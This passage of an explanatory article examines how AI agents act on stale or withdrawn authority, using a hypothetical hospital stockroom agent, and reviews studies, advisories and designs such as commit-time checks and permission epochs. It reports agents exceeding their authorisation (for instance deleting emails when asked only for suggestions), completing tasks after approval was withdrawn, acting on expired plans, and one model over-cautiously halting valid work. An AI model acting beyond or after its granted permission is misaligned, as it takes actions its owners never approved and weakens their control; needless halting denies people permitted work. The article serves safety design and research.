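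A wrong clock on the agent's server does little harm if the two delegations and the rules are stored elsewhere. If the hospital ran the whole system on the server that failed, everything would restart together. The system would check the standing delegation against the wrong date and could present 14-month-old rules as the latest ones. A task delegation that counted only active time would also still be valid for whatever minutes it had left when the fault occurred. Kaul and colleagues have described the design and a way to test it, but have not yet published results.

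### Work that no longer depends on the agent's permission

An agent can start things that continue after its permission ends. Suppose the stockroom agent had set up a monthly repeat order for gloves. Its credential expires in the third month, but the supplier doesn't need the credential to fill the order, so gloves keep arriving while the agent is dormant.

Expiry dates, heartbeats and leases work only if the issuer's system checks every use, and a job the agent has already handed over may run without another check of the original credential. The agent may also have used that credential to obtain another with its own end date. In Zhu and Wang's tests, neither cancelling the task nor ending the authority at its source stopped an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when the service that would carry it out had also installed a barrier against the old authority. The barrier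 held when the researchers restarted the system and when an outdated process tried to continue.

The protocol reports one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a service doesn't reply in time, the protocol reports that nobody can tell, rather than assuming that the shutdown worked. A hospital that ends its agent's permission could check the same thing with its suppliers. If one doesn't answer, the hospital should assume that more gloves may be on their way.

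### Checking permission when an action takes effect

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares checking an agent's permission when a task begins, each time the agent uses something, and just before it delivers the result. Checking only at the start is reliable only if nothing changes afterwards. Checking at every use is correct but can stop a task halfway, so that someone has to undo part of it. Checking at the end prevents an unauthorised delivery but may waste all the preceding work. If an agent began its task before a 14-month gap, a check at the start is little evidence that it still has permission.

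*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a strict form of the late check called commit-time authorization. The service that makes an action final must find a complete and current justification for that exact action, and must do so in the same indivisible step as the action. Otherwise someone could withdraw permission between the check and the purchase. For the tubing, this service would be the hospital's ordering system.

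| What the ordering system needs | In the case of the tubing |
|---|---|
| A live grant | Someone has approved this order and nobody has withdrawn the approval |
| Current premises | The wards still use pumps that the tubing fits |
| Completed dependencies | Any earlier step that the approval required is finished |
| A match with the approved action | The item, quantity and supplier are the ones in the approval |
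| An open path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the agent's run |

All five have to belong to the same justification. Suppose the manager approved the tubing under last year's budget, and her successor approved the same order under this year's budget but then withdrew her approval. A system that checked separately for a live approval and a current budget would find the manager's approval and the successor's budget, and would place an order that has no live approval under this year's budget. Commit-time authorization blocks that order. But if the hospital has a second approval that is complete and current, the order can go ahead even though the first one is stale.

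The method depends on the hospital listing the right premises. If nobody recorded that tubing orders depend on the type of pump, the ordering system cannot check that premise, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover omitted facts. The added software causes little delay, on average less than one millisecond for a purchase-like operation that takes about 50 milliseconds.

When one system handles approvals and another handles orders, the approvals system can issue a reservation that is good for one use and expires after a time τ. If each system's clock is within ε of the true time, the order can go through at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued, since one clock may be slow while the other is fast. With a 60-second reservation and clocks accurate to within a second, the limit is 62 seconds. The agent's clock doesn't affect this limit, so a reservation from before the fault is useless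 14 months later, whatever date the restored server shows. However, if someone withdraws the approval during those 62 seconds, the order can still go through.

Where others use a date, Shajari gives the agent's authority a version number, called an epoch. The system raises it by one whenever that authority changes. In Shajari's example, a trading agent places an order in a queue under epoch 41. New evidence then reduces its trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it and requires a complete new authorisation. The check needs no clock and works equally well after a minute or a year. In the tubing example, the number would have changed only if someone had told the system about the pumps or the new purchasing rules. Shajari has tested the design in one setting, with a simulated broker.

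### Approvals that did not cover the action

Santos-Grueiro also looked for cases in which real products had acted outside an approval. The review covers 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, and the vendors have since fixed all the faults. In 12 of the advisories, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, and the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other 5, the approval survived a change that should have ended it. In one of these, which closely resembles the stockroom case, the operator tightened the policy while an action was waiting in a queue, and the product carried out the action anyway. The review can't show how common such faults are, and 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw.

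Popular software for building agents has a similar gap. When a person approves an action in LangChain's middleware or in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the software does not recheck the approval or the state of the world before it acts. LangGraph keeps an approval given during a pause indefinitely and provides no way to withdraw it. If the manager had approved the tubing a minute before the server failed, an agent built this way could act on her approval 14 months later.

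An agent can also invalidate an approval by its own actions. In one test, five models each received approval for two changes to a record, both based on version 7. Each model submitted its two changes together. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second no longer matched the record, but the unprotected software made the second change anyway in all five cases. The stockroom agent may have done something similar by ordering the gloves, if the finance office approved the tubing based on a budget that the gloves have partly used up.

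### Telling agents about a change

A larger study by Santos-Grueiro tested whether the same five models would notice that their permission had gone. Each model was given 18 tasks on simulated services and told it could make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through a task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal in one version, received a factual notice in another, and had a tool to look up the current status in a third. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorised action. There were 36 runs for each model in each version, but the provider of Claude Fable 5 refused some requests, so that model's figures cover only the runs it answered.

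| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Without a signal, every model finished most of its tasks without authority. The three strongest models almost never finished a task without authority after a notice. Qwen's count of 15 overstates how often it ignored notices, because in 12 of those runs it had sent the change before a notice could arrive. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited most from the status tool. It checked its status in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked in 12 runs, and its count fell only from 30 to 22. The other three models used the tool in fewer than half of their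 runs or not at all, and their results changed little.

The column for no signal looks worse than it should, because the agents could not have discovered 22 of the 36 changes. Their ordinary reading tools would have revealed the other 14, but they still completed the task without authority in 8 to 13 of those cases (6 of 11 for Fable). In separate coding tasks, the three strongest models had a command for checking whether they could still publish to the live system, but none used it before first trying to publish.

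These changes happened within a single short task. A reactivated agent has missed months of such changes, and the people who made them had no reason to notify a machine that was switched off. The study suggests that the hospital's systems should send the agent a list of the approvals that have ended as soon as it restarts, rather than rely on it to look them up.

Notices can also make agents too cautious. In a more artificial test, the models saw a record flagged as valid or invalid and had to either go ahead or stop. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead with only 4 of 215 invalid records, but it also stopped at all 54 valid ones because it would not go ahead without rechecking them, which the test did not allow.

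Agents exceed their permission even when nothing changes. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked for. In one, the user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some. They ran every task in 24 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort, and the agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across combinations, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

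None of these tasks involved an expired permission, but they are relevant to stale authority because the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, as an unrevoked credential does. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 14.0 percent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 percent of the others. Consulting may not have caused the difference, since an agent that asks questions may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user always replied, and the stockroom agent can't expect a reply every time.

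### How long a permission should last

Shorter terms limit how long an agent can keep acting on a permission after the reason for it has disappeared. Suppose, for illustration, that the reason disappears at a random moment during the term and nobody notices until the renewal. The agent then holds the outdated permission for half a term on average, which is about 15 days with monthly renewals and six months with yearly ones. If it places an order every two weeks, it would place about one order on the outdated permission with monthly renewals and 13 with yearly ones.

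A time limit affects a reactivated agent only if the permission expires before the agent comes back. Suppose the agent goes inactive at a random point in the permission's term, and nobody renews the permission during the gap. The chance that it is still valid at reactivation is then 1 − gap/term, or zero if the gap is longer than the term. After a 14-month gap, a one-year permission has expired, while a two-year permission has a 42 percent chance of still being valid. After a two-month gap, a one-year permission has an 83 percent chance of still being valid, while a one-month permission has expired.

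This makes short terms look better in every respect, but someone has to deal with the renewals. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead to fatigue, in which people approve mechanically or grant a broad permission so that the requests stop. Suppose the reviewer notices that a permission has lost its basis with probability p at each renewal. Each time the reviewer misses it, the stale authority lasts for another full term, L. Its average length is then

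L × (1/p − 1/2).

| Renewals a year | Chance that the reviewer notices | Average length of stale authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 60% | 3.5 months |
| 12 | 50% | 1.5 months |
| 12 | 10% | 9.5 months |

Monthly renewals do better than a careful yearly one unless the reviewer's attention falls below about 13 percent. A busy clerk who approves a familiar request every month could well fall below that. If software renews the permission and never refuses, p is zero and the stale authority never ends. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and the other requests that compete for it.

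The broad permissions that people grant to avoid these requests carry their own risk. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that several widely used coding agents keep approvals from one session to the next, and showed that attackers can exploit this.

Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk. An agent can read low-risk information with a narrow credential and a log, while payments and deletions require a new approval from the owner. In the stockroom, the nightly copies could run for a year on one permission, but each large order would need its own approval. Surapani and colleagues also want requests to offer choices such as approving the action once or narrowing its scope.

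A hospital can reduce the number of requests further by making them depend on how long an agent has been out of contact, as well as on the date. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent's identity as registered, active, suspended or retired. The hospital's systems could suspend an active agent after 30 days without contact, measured by their own clock, and let only a person reactivate it. An agent that works every day would never trigger this rule. The stockroom agent would trigger it once, and the purchasing office would receive a single request, 14 months after the fault, for an agent it may not have known it had.

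## Whether AI agents notice that time has passed

If the hospital's systems don't suspend the stockroom agent, the agent has to notice on its own that it was offline. An agent that misses the gap will continue its last mission whatever default its designers chose, because it has no reason to halt, recheck its old plan, look for signs of what the hospital wants now, or discard its old baseline. The stockroom agent will probably send the tubing order, because that is the next item on its list.

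An agent can't tell from a saved conversation alone how long it has been inactive, because the text is the same after 14 months as after a minute. It has to take further steps to avoid acting on an old plan.

1. It learns the time, from a clock or from a date in a message.
2. It concludes that a plan has expired. In the stockroom, this means realising that the winter in the order is over.
3. It acts on that conclusion, here by not sending the order.

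An agent can know the date, and even work out that its plan is out of date, and still carry out the plan.

### Knowing the date and acting on it

Su and colleagues tested these steps separately. Their study used 19 kinds of event, including the health check, visa interviews and driving tests. In each case, a user and an assistant talk on 1 March 2026 about the upcoming event. The assistant keeps notes on the booking, how to prepare, an unrelated invitation, and the user's plan to rest that night and continue the next day. The user later returns and asks how to spend the evening. The notes stay the same, while the return date ranges from 15 days before the event to 120 days after it.

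The study compared five ways of supplying the time:

- The request doesn't mention the date, but the agent can look it up with a clock tool.
- The request includes the current date.
- The software calls the clock for the agent and gives it the result.
- The software states today's date, the date of the event, and whether that date has passed.
- The user asks for advice as of a particular date.

Su and colleagues collected 940 answers from five models through a shared gateway. Four of the models showed their reasoning. All four could do the arithmetic, since each answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly. They also usually looked up the time only when they needed to, calling the clock in 157 of 168 cases when the request gave no date, but in only 30 of 168 when it did.

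The table covers cases where the event had passed and the agent had to look up the date itself. The totals vary because the automated judge could not classify every answer.

| Model | Called the clock | Reasoning noted that the date had passed | Answer still treated the event as upcoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 27 of 27 | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 24 of 25 | 19 of 23 |
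| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 25 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | Not visible | 25 of 26 |

For the first four models, the last column counts only answers given after the model looked up the time. Together, these models treated the past event as upcoming in 42 of those 92 answers. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never looked up the time in these cases and nearly always gave outdated advice.

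In one case, the user returned on 5 June and DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked the clock. It wrote in its reasoning that the health check on 6 May was already a month in the past, but then told the user to write down the appointment for 6 May at 9 am, check the clinic's address, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. Given the same notes and the same time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped the old plan and asked which event the user had in mind.

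Su and colleagues measured how common this mismatch was in 346 answers with visible reasoning, pooled from the three set-ups in which the agent knew the date but nobody had told it that the event was over. The reasoning noted that the date had passed in 342 answers, but 116 of those still recommended the old plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of the 116 mismatches, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. So not every language model has this fault, but a designer can't rule it out just because an agent checks the clock and reasons correctly about the date.

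### What helps an agent to update its plan

Su and colleagues also paired answers from the same model about the same event, one given with extra information about the time and one without. The table shows how many answers treated a past event as upcoming.

| Information supplied | Matched pairs | Errors without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the request | 118 | 71 | 28 |
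| Result of a clock call | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Whether the event's date had passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

A clock result mostly helped qwen3-vl-plus, which had not been calling the clock. Its errors fell from 25 to 0, which accounts for most of the improvement in that row. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which usually called the clock anyway, went only from 21 errors to 19. It made no errors when the software stated outright that the date had passed.

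The models did not make fewer errors after a longer gap. When they received the clock result, errors rose from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days. When they had to look up the time themselves, errors barely changed, from 34 of 55 after 30 days to 35 of 55 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that the models attach words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes to the day the user returns. That could explain why they repeat the old plan, but not why they do so more often after four months than after one. These results don't show what would happen after 14 months, but they give no reason to expect that models will always notice a very long gap.

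The agents also tended to write as if the event had taken place. When the software told them that the date had passed, 102 of 189 answers contained wording that suggested completion, although no record showed whether the user had attended. The count came from a list of words and includes hedged phrases, so it probably overstates the problem. In the stockroom, an agent making the same mistake would assume that the gloves had arrived because their delivery date had passed, so it would not look for a missing delivery.

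These results come from invented service conversations in Chinese, and none of the five models is from a leading US developer. Automated judges scored the answers, though a second judge agreed with the first in 366 of 379 cases on whether an answer treated the event as upcoming. When the researchers repeated 48 of the tests, the verdict on this question stayed the same in only 35.

The agents in the study also only gave advice. A user who reads a reminder about last month's health check will notice the mistake, but there may be nobody to read the stockroom agent's order before it goes out. However, an agent might take more care over a purchase than over a vague question about the evening, which the study did not test.

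### When to look something up again

An agent can easily tell whether an event with a date has passed. Most of what the stockroom agent remembers has no such date, so it has to judge how long a stock count or a supplier's price remains reliable. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement with a dataset called TicToc.

TicToc contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings. In each conversation, an agent has already used a tool, for example to look up an airline's baggage rules, and the user then asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call a tool again. Each conversation comes in three versions, with different lengths of time before the last question. In fast-changing settings such as a stock market, the gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours. In slow-changing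 settings such as airline baggage rules, they average three minutes, three days and three months.

At least five people judged what the agent should do in each version. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and dropped the other 46 percent. They scored models by

score = ½ × (share of "check again" cases in which the model checked + share of "just answer" cases in which it just answered).

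A model that always checks or never checks scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 percent. The timestamps made most models call tools more often, both when people thought a new check was needed and when people thought the earlier result could safely be reused.

In the hiatus study, Su and colleagues' models nearly always noted in their reasoning that the date had passed. The six Qwen3 models studied by Cheng and colleagues usually failed at this earlier step. Their reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of cases and included any word about time in at most 16 percent. The models were given the time but mostly didn't consider it. They checked more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough measure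 of how much time had passed. That would mislead a reactivated agent, because no messages accumulate while it is off.

Cheng and colleagues then calculated the elapsed time for the models and added it to each message. This helped only a few models, and by no more than 4 percentage points. In the hiatus study, a statement from the software removed the error completely, but that statement contained different information. A model told "three months have passed" must still decide whether baggage rules change in three months, whereas a model told "the date of the event has passed" has been given the conclusion. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that telling the stockroom agent "you were offline for 14 months" may help much less than telling it "this order has expired".

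*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiated a job contract with a time limit of four to six minutes. When the agents knew only the total time, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message also showed the time remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300, and ran out of time or walked away in the rest. The agents were able to negotiate, since they reached a deal at least 98 percent of the time when the limit was a number of turns. Cues that only conveyed urgency sometimes worked better than the countdown in seconds.

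Agents can learn to judge time better. A general reminder that time passes had little or no effect in TicToc, but detailed rules with examples substantially helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Cheng and colleagues also trained five small open models on the human preferences, and all five improved greatly, even in settings left out of the training.

TicToc's task is also easier than reactivation in three ways. A user is always present, an unnecessary lookup wastes only a little time, and the longest gaps are six months. If the stockroom agent wrongly relies on its old stock count, the hospital may receive a delivery it can't use.

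### Outdated memories

Sometimes an agent receives evidence that a memory is out of date, but the evidence doesn't mention the memory. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such cases in *STALE*. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg. An assistant that then plans a bicycle commute has kept both facts without connecting them.

Chao and colleagues tested each case with three questions. One was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. Another assumed the old fact was still true, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, whose right answer depended on the new fact. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 percent overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent.

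Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMEM, that reviews old memories whenever new evidence arrives and marks them as stale, replaced or uncertain. It runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and raised that model's overall score from 8.7 percent to 68.0 percent. In the table, a direct change is a change to the remembered fact itself, such as a move to another city, and a knock-on change is a change to something else that affects that fact, such as the broken leg.

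| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct change | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on change | CUPMEM, direct change | CUPMEM, knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| A request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| An ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but accepted the same fact when a request assumed it was true. This matters at reactivation because the agent's saved task list contains requests of the same kind. For example, "Send the tubing order" assumes that the hospital still wants the tubing. Software that resumes a run from saved state passes this assumption to the agent without checking it.

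Marking memories before the agent starts to plan greatly improved CUPMEM's resistance to false assumptions, which supports the approach. But CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so a correct label in memory does not guarantee a correct plan. It also relies on a list of fact types that its designers wrote in advance.

In *STALE*, the new evidence is always in the conversation, and the agent only has to connect it with the old memory. A reactivated agent received no messages about the new pumps, so it would first have to look for the evidence and then make the connection that these models often missed.

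### Links and tokens that expire

*ContractBench* (Wang, He et al., 2026) tests agents on items that expire a set time after they are issued, such as download links and login tokens. The agent usually has to copy these items exactly. In one task, three links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that starts with the 10-second link gets all three files, but one that leaves that link until last reaches it after 16 seconds, when it has already expired.

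Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 38 models tested, passing 77.8 percent of its runs across 33 tasks. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 passed 70.7 percent, GPT-5.1 48.5 percent, and GPT-5.2 74.8 percent. These figures don't measure awareness of time alone, because many failures came from miscopied text, including most of the additional failures GPT-5.1 had compared with GPT-5.

Wang and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs with a hint about what went wrong. It passed 8 with the correct hint, 6 with no hint and 5 with a false one. The hints did not help with timing errors. An agent that learns it waited too long still can't use an expired link. Wang and colleagues recommend giving agents machine-readable expiry times and having other software enforce waiting periods.

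The lifetimes in *ContractBench* are mostly short, and the agent stays active throughout. The benchmark's servers also reject anything that has expired, so even an agent that ignores the time receives an error. But the stockroom's ordering system would accept the tubing order.

Neither *STALE* nor *ContractBench* includes newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which may do better. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, both models almost always respected a notice that permission had been withdrawn. That agrees with the hiatus study, where models also did well when they were told what had changed.

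### A check outside the model

The date calculations don't need a language model. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use a hidden signal for elapsed time, but they consider ordinary code more transparent and reliable for simple checks of expiry dates and deadlines. For the stockroom agent, a small program could do these checks at every start, before the model receives its task list.

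1. It measures the gap as a halting agent would, from an outside clock and the last log entry.
2. It compares today's date with every date in the agent's records, including delivery dates, approvals and the end of each mandate.
3. It writes a plain statement about each item, such as "The gloves were due 13 months ago. No record shows whether they arrived."
4. It moves expired tasks from the task list to a history file, so that the agent can still consult them but doesn't receive them as instructions.
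5. It tells the ordering system to refuse any purchase under an expired task until someone with authority renews it.

The statement in the third step includes both the length of the gap and the conclusion, because models in the hiatus study did best when the software supplied the conclusion. It also includes a note that the outcome is unknown, to discourage the agent from assuming that the gloves arrived. Su and colleagues did not test that addition, so designers would have to test whether it works.

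Moving old tasks to a history file preserves what is still useful in them. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' memories, points out that a stale memory may no longer support a current decision but can remain valid as a historical record. The hospital may need the old glove order to settle a bill, even though the agent should not act on it again.

The refusal in the last step is necessary because a clear statement may not always be enough. After the software reported that an event's date had passed, none of the 189 answers that Su and colleagues could classify treated the event as upcoming. But even if the trials were independent, zero failures in 189 would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1.6 percent (3 divided by 189, a common rule of thumb for a 95 percent limit). The uncertainty is larger because the trials reused the same events and models. An ordering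 system that refuses expired purchases, as commit-time authorization requires, doesn't depend on how the model responds to the statement.

### What a date check misses

The program can only compare dates that somebody recorded. The tubing order has no end date, only the word "winter", so code that looks for dates will not flag it. Designers could make the program treat any undated task as expired after, for example, 90 days without activity. This would stop the tubing order, but it would also stop undated tasks that the hospital still wants, such as the nightly copies.

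The program's report could also make the agent too confident. If the manager had authorised tubing purchases for two years, the program would correctly report after 14 months that the authorisation had not expired, but it would have no information about the pumps. The report should therefore use "not expired" rather than words such as "valid".

When one fact becomes outdated, others that depend on it may be outdated too. If an agent managing a hospital stockroom learns that the wards have new pumps, it should also doubt its usage figures, its preferred supplier and the amount of space it planned for the boxes, none of which has an expiry date. *PACMI* tries to handle such cases by recording which memories depend on which others and updating them together. Each of its test cases contains one new fact and six earlier memories, but a hospital stockroom may have thousands of records whose connections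 nobody has written down.

The check also helps only if the clock is right. Siavoshian and colleagues' model chose the right action in 93 percent of cases when given the correct elapsed time and in 55 percent when given none. When the researchers supplied times from other cases, it was right in only 33 percent, because it followed the false time. An agent that trusts a program with a wrong clock could likewise do worse than one with no information about the date.

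Even with the right time, the program can show the agent only which dates have passed and which outcomes are unknown. The agent then knows what to ask, but it has to get the answers from the hospital's current records or staff.
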